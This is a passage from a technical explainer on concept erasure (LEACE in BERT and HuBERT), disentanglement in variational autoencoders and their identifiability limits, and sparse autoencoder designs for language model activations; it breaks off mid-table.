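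Many projections make the averages equal. LEACE uses the one that changes the representation least, by mean squared distance, in three steps:

1. It whitens the data, which means rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated.
2. It projects the whitened data onto the directions that covary with the concept.
3. It reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original representation.

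As a formula, with μ for the overall average, W for the whitening matrix and P for the projection in the second step:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

For a concept with k values, this removes at most k − 1 directions.

In the code (a+b, b), the average is (1, 0) when a is +1 and (−1, 0) when a is −1. Deleting the first dimension would make these averages equal, but it would also delete one copy of b, and the mean squared change would be 2. LEACE instead subtracts the difference between the two dimensions, which is a, from the first dimension. This leaves (b, b), and the mean squared change is only 1. The projection is oblique because it measures a along a diagonal but subtracts it along the first axis.

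A linear probe would also compute a as the first dimension minus the second. But removing the probe's direction leaves the sum of the two dimensions, a + 2b, and another probe can still use that sum to predict a on three out of four inputs.

| Method | Number in the subspace | What remains | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a | a + 2b | 100% | 75% |
| Class averages | a + b | b | 75% | 50% |
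| LEACE | a | (b, b) | 100% | 50% |

The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for erasing it. An older erasure method, INLP, removes a probe's directions, trains a new probe on what remains and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representations. After 20 rounds, a probe could still do better than guessing, even though INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

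The choice of eraser also affects estimates of how much a model relies on a concept. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. A method based on covariance without whitening raised the error to 3.24, probably because it damaged other information.

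LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes. In the encrypted pair (r, a·r), the averages are zero for both values of a, so LEACE leaves the pair unchanged, including all its information about a. If r were a person's profession and a their gender, a linear probe could still recover gender among people of the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that an attribute can remain recoverable in this way after LEACE.

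This may explain one of Belrose and colleagues' own results. They trained a classifier to predict professions from BERT's representations of short biographies, and measured the gap between how well it recognised women's professions and men's. Erasing gender from the representations reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

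### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues used the same biographies, with 2 genders and 28 professions. They estimated the subspaces on one set of data, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The second concept is profession in the upper half of the table and gender in the lower half.

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
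| Gender | Best case | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Gender | LDA | 99.3% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Gender | Covariance | 99.1% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Profession | Best case | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |
| Profession | LDA | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
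| Profession | Covariance | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |

All four methods found a gender subspace with almost perfect retention. But a probe could still predict gender with about 99% accuracy after the logistic regression or LDA subspace was removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that BERT stores gender redundantly and that several different subspaces may each hold all the gender information. A study that describes the shape or position of a gender subspace may therefore be describing only one of several.

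The figures also follow the pattern of the (a+b, b) example. As the formulas predict, LEACE has the same retention and purity as LDA because it reads the same directions, and the same leakage as the covariance method because it erases the same directions. LDA and LEACE therefore differ only in what they remove, which explains the large difference in their leakage.

Probes can also disagree because, according to *Probing the Probes* (2025), many directions fit the data when a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly, and which one the probe learns depends on the training algorithm. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the directions researchers add to activations to steer a model aren't unique either. Two of their sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions but had similar effects, though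 this may only mean that neither had much effect.

Disentanglement was asymmetric. The gender subspace has only one dimension, which is too few to distinguish 28 professions, and removing it barely affects predictions of profession. The profession subspace is larger, and a probe can predict gender from it with 73% accuracy under LEACE. Removing it raises the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Some overlap is probably unavoidable because the proportion of women differs between professions, so a person's profession helps predict their gender.

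### Phones and speakers in HuBERT

In speech, the sound and the speaker vary more independently. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (Liu, Tang and Goldwater, 2023) averaged the representations for each speaker and for each phone (a speech sound, such as a vowel). The main directions in which speakers differed were nearly perpendicular to those in which phones differed. In the largest model, removing the speaker directions raised the error in identifying speakers from 0.5% to 82%, while the error for phones stayed at about 25%. When the removed directions came from other speakers, the speaker error rose only to 66%. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar separation for information about neighbouring sounds.

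Naowarat and colleagues applied all four measures to the 768-dimensional eleventh layer of HuBERT, another speech model. They estimated subspaces for 39 phones and 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on recordings of 40 other speakers, which contained the same phones.

| Subspace | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Best case | 87.8% | 7.8% | 97.3% | 20.1% |
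| Phones | Random directions | 57.9% | 87.6% | 92.5% | 22.5% |
| Phones | Class averages | 76.6% | 29.6% | 94.6% | 21.1% |
| Phones | LEACE | 82.6% | 29.6% | 94.3% | 21.2% |
| Speakers | Best case | 79.9% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 12.2% |
| Speakers | Random directions | 7.5% | 77.4% | 42.3% | 12.4% |
| Speakers | Class averages | 18.1% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| Speakers | LEACE | 48.9% | 54.4% | 88.3% | 12.5% |

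The LEACE subspace contains most of the information about phones. Removing it cuts phone accuracy to 29.6%, while removing a random subspace of the same size has almost no effect. Its retention is weaker evidence, because the random subspace already gives 57.9%. The speaker subspace is well separated from phones, but it holds speaker information much less completely, with more remaining outside it than inside. If the speaker subspace is instead built from the class averages that Liu and colleagues used, a probe can identify phones from it 61% of the time. Their comparison of directions hadn't revealed this.

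### Why erasure fails on new data

LEACE makes the class averages equal only in the data used to calculate them. Even in a new sample with the same classes, the averages differ slightly, and a probe with hundreds of dimensions can combine many small differences. Leakage for gender in BERT was 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Leakage rose to 68.5% after Naowarat and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict professions and estimated the subspace again.

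New classes cause a larger problem because the averages of 40 speakers can differ from one another in at most 39 directions, and a new speaker may differ from them in other directions. To check this explanation, Naowarat and colleagues estimated the speaker subspace from the same recordings they used to train the probe. Leakage fell to 2.7%, which is chance level.

They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers, none of whom appeared in the test, and varied its size.

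| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 83.9% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 36.6% |
| 768 (all) | 80.0% | 2.7% | 12.2% | 92.1% |

With 40 dimensions, adding speakers raised retention from 48.9% to 60.9%, so the small sample was part of the problem. A subspace with 700 of the 768 dimensions captured almost all the speaker information, but also almost all the phone information, and a probe could identify phones from it with an error of 13.9%. A subspace that large hardly concentrates anything, and a random one of the same size would probably also have high retention.

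Speaker accuracy also rises gradually as the subspace grows. The first 40 dimensions give about three quarters of the attainable accuracy, and hundreds more add the rest in ever smaller amounts. The phone information is surprisingly robust to removing these dimensions. Interference is still at 17.1% after 500 are removed, so phones must also be readable from many parts of the space.

A projection's ability to concentrate a concept depends partly on whether the concept has a fixed set of values. One direction can hold nearly all the linear information about a choice between two labels. With speaker identity, researchers only see a sample of all speakers, and a subspace small enough to exclude other concepts misses some of the differences between speakers outside that sample. Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and languages.

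## Training a model to give each factor its own dimension

A projection works on an already trained model. Researchers have also tried to train models that give each factor its own dimension from the start, ideally without labels. Most of these models are versions of the variational autoencoder.

### Variational autoencoders and β

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder and a decoder. For each image, the encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for every latent j, then draws the latent's value from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The decoder rebuilds the image from these noisy values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for departing from the prior, a fixed distribution that is usually normal with mean 0 and variance 1 for every latent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from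 another:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

An unused latent has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every image, so it incurs no penalty. To carry information, a latent must have little noise and a mean that differs between images, and the penalty rises as the noise shrinks.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied this penalty by a number β greater than 1:

L = reconstruction error + β · KL

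They expected that a model with less room for information would learn a more efficient code, and that a prior with independent latents would push the model to encode independent factors in separate latents.

They tested this on dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that vary in position, size and angle. They took pairs of images that had one factor in common, averaged the differences between the latents of each pair, and trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from that average. The classifier was right 99.2% of the time for a β-VAE with β = 4, but only 61.6% of the time for an ordinary VAE. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, scored 84.9%. Chen and colleagues point out that this test doesn't check whether each factor has its own latent. For instance, the β-VAE represented the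 angle with two latents, which resembled the angle's sine and cosine.

A higher β increases the penalty for using each latent. By the formula, a latent with σ = 0.1 whose values match the prior overall adds a penalty of about 2.3 per image, or 9.2 when β is 4. Using that latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty. Higgins and colleagues found that raising β could blur the reconstructions and lose factors that change only a few pixels. When β was too high, the model could use fewer latents than there were factors, so it mixed the factors again.

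### Penalising dependence between latents

Chen and colleagues showed that the average KL penalty is the sum of three parts:

average KL = I(z; x) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(zⱼ, prior)

The first part is the information that the latents z carry about the image x, and the last compares each latent's overall distribution with the prior. The middle part is the total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from being independent:

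TC(z) = Σⱼ H(zⱼ) − H(z)

In the plain code (a, b), each dimension has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so the total correlation is 0. In the rotated code (u, v), each dimension has an entropy of 1.5 bits but the pair still has 2, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, so it also penalises information that the decoder needs. β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation. On dSprites and on computer-drawn faces, it achieved a higher mutual information gap (MIG) than β-VAE at high values of β, and it modelled the data better. FactorVAE penalises the same quantity but estimates it with an extra network. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) combines the β-VAE and FactorVAE penalties in a single loss.

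Penalising dependence between the latents favours the plain code over the rotated one when factors have only two values. But if the latents are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, they stay independent after any rotation, so the penalty is the same for every orientation. The prior pushes the latents towards this distribution, so something else must line the factors up with the axes.

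### Why the latents line up with the axes

In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced the alignment to the encoder's noise. A VAE normally adds independent noise to each latent, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix. Researchers probably chose this for convenience, but it means that rotating the latent space changes the loss.

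Suppose there are two latents, and a small change in the first alters the image three times as much as the same change in the second. The two changes affect the image in perpendicular ways. The noise then adds an error of

9σ₁² + σ₂²

For informative latents, the KL penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through −log σ₁² − log σ₂², so a given penalty fixes the product σ₁σ₂, which we call s. The total error is lowest, at 6s, when the second latent has three times as much noise as the first.

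After a rotation by 45 degrees, both latents have the same effect on the image. The error becomes 5σ₁² + 5σ₂², which can't go below 10s. The loss therefore favours the original axes, where the model can use less noise for the latent that affects the image more. If the encoder could also correlate the noise between latents, it could rotate the noise along with the code and bring the minimum back to 6s. If both latents had affected the image equally before the rotation, the minimum would be the same at every angle.

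Rolínek and colleagues proved that at every optimum of a simplified VAE loss, small changes in different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. They then trained β-VAEs with a full covariance matrix, which removes the preference for particular axes. The scores below come from a variant of MIG.

| Data | β-VAE | β-VAE with full covariance | Plain autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
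| Two artificial factors, linear | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two artificial factors, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The full covariance matrix removed most of the advantage on dSprites, although the prior was the same. The score of 0.33 is also far below the 99.2% that Higgins and colleagues reported for similar models on the same images, partly because MIG penalises a factor that takes up two latents.

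Later work supports this explanation. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) found that separate noise makes a linear model learn the PCA directions rather than others that fit the data equally well. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) added a penalty for non-perpendicular effects to normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that don't normally disentangle factors. This improved their disentanglement, which suggests that the rest of the VAE isn't essential.

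The method works when each factor changes the image in its own way and by a different amount. Whether this holds depends on the data, so dimensions with perpendicular effects may not correspond to separate factors.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions. The argument is easiest to follow with two independent factors f = (f₁, f₂), both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a generator g that turns them into images:

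1. Rotate the factors by 45 degrees to get h = Rf. Each entry of h depends on both factors, but the two entries are again independent and normal with the same mean and variance.
2. Define a new generator that undoes the rotation before drawing the image: g′(h) = g(R⁻¹h).
3. Both generators produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies. A learner that sees only the images can't tell whether f or h is the true set of factors.
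4. A code that gives each entry of f its own dimension mixes the entries of h, and vice versa. Any code the learner chooses is therefore entangled for at least one of the two generators.

The theorem also covers independent factors with other continuous distributions. We can convert each factor to its percentile, convert the percentile to a value from a normal distribution, rotate the vector of these values, and convert back. The new factors have the same distributions as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the result holds even with an infinite amount of data.

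Yes/no factors have a similar problem. In the code (a, ab), the second number is +1 if a and b agree and −1 if they don't. If a and b are independent and each value is equally common, a and ab are also independent. The total correlation is then 0, as in the plain code (a, b), even though the second dimension mixes both factors.

The theorem doesn't rule out success on real images, whose generators may have structure that a method can exploit. But it means the method needs a bias toward some solutions over others that fit equally well, and this bias must suit the data. The diagonal noise in a VAE creates one such bias.

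### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the existing preferences worked. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven artificial datasets, using six methods, including β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE. They ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each strength to set the starting weights and other random choices. The networks were otherwise the same.

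On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. The seed mattered enough that a run with a poor setting often outscored a run with a good one.

People without labels can't tell which run was lucky, because reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels weren't reliable guides to disentanglement. The researchers also carried over the best setting from one case to another and compared it with a model chosen at random. With the same dataset and score but a new seed, the carried-over setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

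As the penalties became stronger, the noisy latents generally became less correlated, but the means μⱼ unexpectedly became more correlated. People normally use the means as the representation, but most of the methods enforced independence on the noisy latents instead. DIP-VAE-I was an exception because it penalises correlations between the means directly.

### Labels and paired examples

Labels give a learner information that the images alone don't contain, but labelling only some factors may not be enough. If a model has labels for a and must make its other latent independent of a, it can still learn (a, ab) instead of (a, b). *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) provides a framework for working out what different kinds of partial information guarantee. It considers labels for some factors, pairs of images that match in a factor, and pairs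 ranked by a factor.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that needs even less information. The method learns from pairs of images that share some factors, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm. Nobody has to label which factors changed.

Such pairs rule out the rotated solution, because changing only f₂ changes one dimension of the plain code but both dimensions of the rotated code. The pairs must cover changes in different factors. Pairs that change only b would not rule out the code (a, ab), since only its second dimension depends on b, but changing a changes both dimensions.

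The theorem assumes continuous, independent factors and a smooth generator that never turns different factor values into the same image. It also assumes unlimited pairs and a known number of changed factors. For every factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one kept fixed in both of two randomly chosen pairs. Any model that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of the pairs has one latent per factor, though the order and scale of the latents are arbitrary.

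In practice, the number of changed factors is unknown, so the researchers' algorithm estimates it for every pair:

1. It encodes both images and computes how much each latent's distribution differs between them.
2. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest differences.
3. It treats latents below the threshold as shared and replaces their two distributions with an average.
4. It trains the VAE to rebuild both images from the result.

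The researchers compared 6,000 models trained on pairs with 9,000 trained without them, on five datasets that included photographs of a real robot arm. The models trained on pairs consistently disentangled the factors better. They usually did best with β = 1, so they didn't need the stronger penalty that blurs reconstructions. Reconstruction error on pairs was also a useful guide for choosing, without labels, which model to use.

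Performance was better when fewer factors changed. An older method that assumes its input lists every changed factor got worse when the input listed only one of several. The pairs were somewhat idealised, since the researchers created them by choosing which known factors to change. Frames from an ordinary video may not vary all the factors in the way the theorem requires.

### Auxiliary variables

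Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. This is possible without labels when the mixing is linear and the sources aren't normally distributed. The impossibility argument applies when the mixing is nonlinear, and ICA researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 1999.

One way around this problem is to record an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place of each observation. The factors must be independent of one another for each value of this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently different ways.

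To see why this helps, suppose two normal factors both have a variance of 1 at night, but the first has a variance of 4 during the day. At night, every rotation of the factors gives independent dimensions. During the day, the dimensions of the 45-degree rotation have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent. Only the original axes give independent dimensions at both times. If both variances had risen to 4, every rotation would still have given independent dimensions, and the change would not have helped identify the factors.

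Under these conditions, theorems guarantee one latent per factor, again up to order and scale. The auxiliary variable doesn't have to label the factors, but someone has to find one that affects them in this way.

### Sparse influence

Another assumption is that each factor directly affects only a few things. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies it to physical quantities such as the masses of colliding objects. The model encodes these unknown quantities as latents, using observations of the system's motion, and predicts each next step from them. Training penalises the number of connections between latents and parts of the system.

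In their simplest example, one quantity affects only the first part of the system and another affects only the second, so there are two connections. If the model instead learns half the sum and half the difference of the two quantities as its latents, both parts depend on both latents, which requires four connections. The penalty therefore favours learning the two quantities separately.

Their theorem assumes that the model predicts the system perfectly with no more connections than the true system has, along with some technical conditions. It guarantees one latent per quantity if no quantity affects everything that another one affects. For example, suppose the first quantity affects parts A and B, and the second affects only B. The model can then replace the second quantity with the sum of both without adding a connection, so the second isn't recoverable.

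The condition becomes easier to meet when connections vary over time. Two balls affect each other only when they collide, so a quantity may have an influence of its own at one moment but not at another. Sparsity provides no information if every quantity always affects every other. Baumgartner and colleagues report that their method recovered the quantities well in four simulated systems where other methods failed.

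### Restricting the values of latents

*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* restricts the code instead of using extra observations. Hsu and colleagues allow each latent only 10 values, which the model adjusts during training. The model rounds each encoder output to the nearest allowed value before passing it to the decoder. Because many images have to reuse the same few values, training favours giving each value a consistent meaning. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights towards zero, encourages simple mappings between codes and images.

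The table shows the InfoMEC scores, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Quantized autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Quantized, same values for all latents | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Quantized, without weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.48 |

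Hsu and colleagues compared only autoencoders with near-perfect reconstructions, so the quantized model didn't gain its modularity by discarding detail. On photographs of a real robot, its modularity was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the plain autoencoder. But its explicitness was lower (0.63 versus 0.72), so linear probes extracted less of the information.

Unlike the methods with pairs or auxiliary variables, this one has no guarantee. With two allowed values per latent, (a, b) and (a, ab) fit equally well, and only the preference for simple mappings can distinguish them. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping is close to the true one, but write that they don't understand why the method works so well. They also acknowledge that the test data may favour the method, because the true factors also have a limited number of values.

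### Realistic data and the cost of separation

Real datasets rarely come with a complete list of factors. Correlated factors are also a problem for models with independent latents. Do and Tran give the example of beards and short hair, which often occur together in men. If each had its own latent, the latents would be correlated too.

One solution is to learn the separation on artificial data and transfer it to real data. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trained the pair-based method on artificial textured shapes with known factors, then applied it to microscope images without factor labels. The paper reports good disentanglement, and classification was considerably more accurate when the model started from a pretrained network's features instead of raw pixels. Microscopy is a favourable case because the images vary in fairly few factors.

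In medical images, researchers often want to separate only two factors, the diagnosis and a confounder that happens to predict it in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared methods that give each factor its own two-dimensional subspace. With the less successful methods, plots of the diagnosis subspace still showed images clustered by confounder. A method that penalised dependence and rebalanced the training data consistently left no visible clusters. The clustering matched the accuracy of a classifier that predicted the confounder from the same subspace, though a plot can't prove that all the information about the confounder is gone.

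Separating factors can reduce performance on other tasks by removing useful information. *Balancing Information Preservation and Disentanglement in Self-Supervised Music Representation Learning* (2025) found that models with better reconstructions generally classified music more accurately. Adding a reconstruction objective allowed some separation without losing useful information, but the models that separated factors most strongly preserved less information overall.

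Separating factors can also improve performance. *FlowComposer* (2026) examined a system that recognises new combinations of attributes and objects in photographs, with one branch for attributes and another for objects. Probes could still predict attributes from the object branch, and objects from the attribute branch, far better than chance. The component that separates the two also discarded useful information on some datasets, but removing that component clearly reduced performance on all three datasets tested.

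## Recoding activations so that few dimensions are active

Disentanglement methods require training a new model, often with artificial data or extra information about the factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on an existing model and needs no labels. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly all the numbers are zero. The method assumes that the model has many features but uses only a few for any given input. If so, a long enough list could give every feature its own entry, or latent.

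### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, a layer of latents and a decoder. For a vector of activations x, the encoder computes each latent fᵢ from a weighted sum, and the decoder adds up one direction dᵢ for every active latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The decoder directions together are called the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

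The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each activation is multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of its direction, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

An earlier example stored two rare features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. An SAE with two latents, whose decoder directions are +1 and −1, turns h = 1 into (1, 0) and h = −1 into (0, 1). The code is twice as long as the original, but at most one latent is active. Real SAEs do this on a larger scale. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) recoded 768-dimensional activations from a small language model as 4,096 latents, of which only 40 were active for any one input.

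### Why sparsity selects axes

PCA selects directions by variance. If two features are independent and have equal variance, every direction in their plane has the same variance, so PCA can't distinguish the features from any rotation of them.

Sparsity can distinguish between rotations of the same code. When only the first feature is active, the code is (1, 0). Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The length is still 1, because 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, but the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) rises from 1 to 1.41. For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, the L1 norm is cos θ + sin θ, which is lowest when the feature lies on an axis.

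This works only for features that are usually absent. The concepts a and b from the first worked example are always +1 or −1, so the plain code (a, b) has an L1 norm of 2, while the rotated code has a norm of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the rotated code. Suppose instead that each feature is independently active with probability p, taking the values +1 and −1 equally often, and is 0 otherwise. The average L1 norm is then 2p on the original axes and 1.41 × p(2 − p) after the rotation, so the penalty favours the original axes only if each feature is active less than 59% of the time.

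### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent with a direction of length 1, a true value of 1 and activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

A ReLU with a negative bias has a related problem. As in the toy model's pentagon, the bias removes small amounts of interference but also lowers the readings of features that are present. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. They also replaced the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which counts the active latents regardless of their strength. A third design, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest readings for each input and sets the rest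 to zero.

The table applies the three designs to some invented readings, where everything above 0.5 is a real feature and everything below is interference.

| Readings | ReLU, bias of −0.35 | JumpReLU, threshold of 0.35 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.45, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.65, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
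| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.25, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0, 0 |

TopK makes mistakes in the last two rows because it always keeps two latents. In the second row it lets interference through, and in the third it drops a real feature.

JumpReLU is harder to train. For a single input, a tiny change in the threshold usually changes nothing, so ordinary training gets no signal about which way to move it. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, because a slightly higher threshold switches off the few latents whose readings were just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from readings in a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if switching those latents off reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

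In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations at least as well as TopK at the same level of sparsity, and better than an earlier design called Gated. Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) than Gated did. These latents tended to be less interpretable, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total, or under 80 per SAE.

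### Each design assumes a geometry

The choice of design also affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the set of activation vectors that switch on a given latent. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If a model represents one concept by medium values along some direction, and other concepts by low and high values, a threshold that excludes the low values still lets in the high ones.

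In a TopK SAE, a latent is active only if its reading is among the k largest, so the region of activations where it is active has several flat boundaries and can fit some concepts that a single boundary can't. But TopK relies on the assumption that all concepts take up the same number of dimensions. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. A fixed k therefore allows too many active latents for some concepts or too few for others.

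| Design | Active latents | Concepts must be separable by | Concepts can differ in dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Varies by input | A flat boundary | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Varies by input | A flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | Always k | Angle | No |

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed these weaknesses on artificial data and on activations from real models. They also built SpaDE, an SAE that allows for concepts with curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the other SAEs missed. They compared their result to the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, since both imply that a method succeeds only if its built-in assumptions suit the data. If an SAE doesn't find a concept, the model may still represent it in a form the SAE can't isolate.

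### When a sparse code is unique

Even with the right geometry, several sparse codes might explain the same activations. In the simplest case, the directions are already known. Suppose two different codes, each with at most m active latents, produce the same x. Their difference has at most 2m non-zero entries, and the directions for those entries, weighted by the difference, add up to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2m directions is linearly independent, so x then has only one such code. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the equivalent condition that the dictionary's spark, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, is greater than 2m.

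The five features in a pentagon have a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so only codes with one active feature are guaranteed to be unique. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 1, they produce the same point as feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62. The L1 penalty is lower for feature 2, the wrong answer, at 0.62 compared with 2 for the correct code.

High-dimensional spaces allow many more active latents. In 768 dimensions, directions chosen at random almost certainly have a spark of 769, which is enough for 384 active latents. But this guarantee assumes a perfect reconstruction. If some error is allowed, two sets of directions that are almost dependent can reconstruct the same activation. A standard way to rule this out is to require that no two directions overlap by more than 1/(2m − 1). For m = 40 active latents, the limit is 0.013. No dictionary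 of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can satisfy it, because at least one pair must overlap by more than 0.03.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) cites a weaker guarantee that a code with K active features out of N can be recovered with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds about K log(N/K). For 40 active features out of 4,096, this is about 185 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, so 768 would be plenty.

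An SAE also has to learn the directions, which requires varied data. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, no amount of data shows where one ends and the other begins. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to make consistency between SAEs a priority, lists varied coefficients as one classic condition and the spark as the other. Nelson and colleagues prove a version for SAEs with imperfect reconstructions. Two SAEs will have nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign, under these conditions:

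- The reconstruction error is small.
- Latents occur in many different combinations and with varied strengths.
- The directions are close to perpendicular within the combinations that actually occur.

The third condition is easier to meet than the usual requirement, which covers every possible combination.

### Different seeds, different codes

Nelson and colleagues tested how stable SAEs are by training them several times on the same data with different random seeds. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs and measured the cosine similarity between the matched latents' directions, which is 1 for identical directions. To compare which latents were active on each input, they divided the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either.

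One dataset was artificial, with 4,096 random directions and exactly 40 active features per input. The other contained activations from Pythia-160M. AbsTopK is a TopK variant that also allows negative latents, so one latent can represent both ends of an axis. The last variant adds a penalty for overlapping directions and an encoder that refines its output in five steps.

| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
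|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Artificial | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
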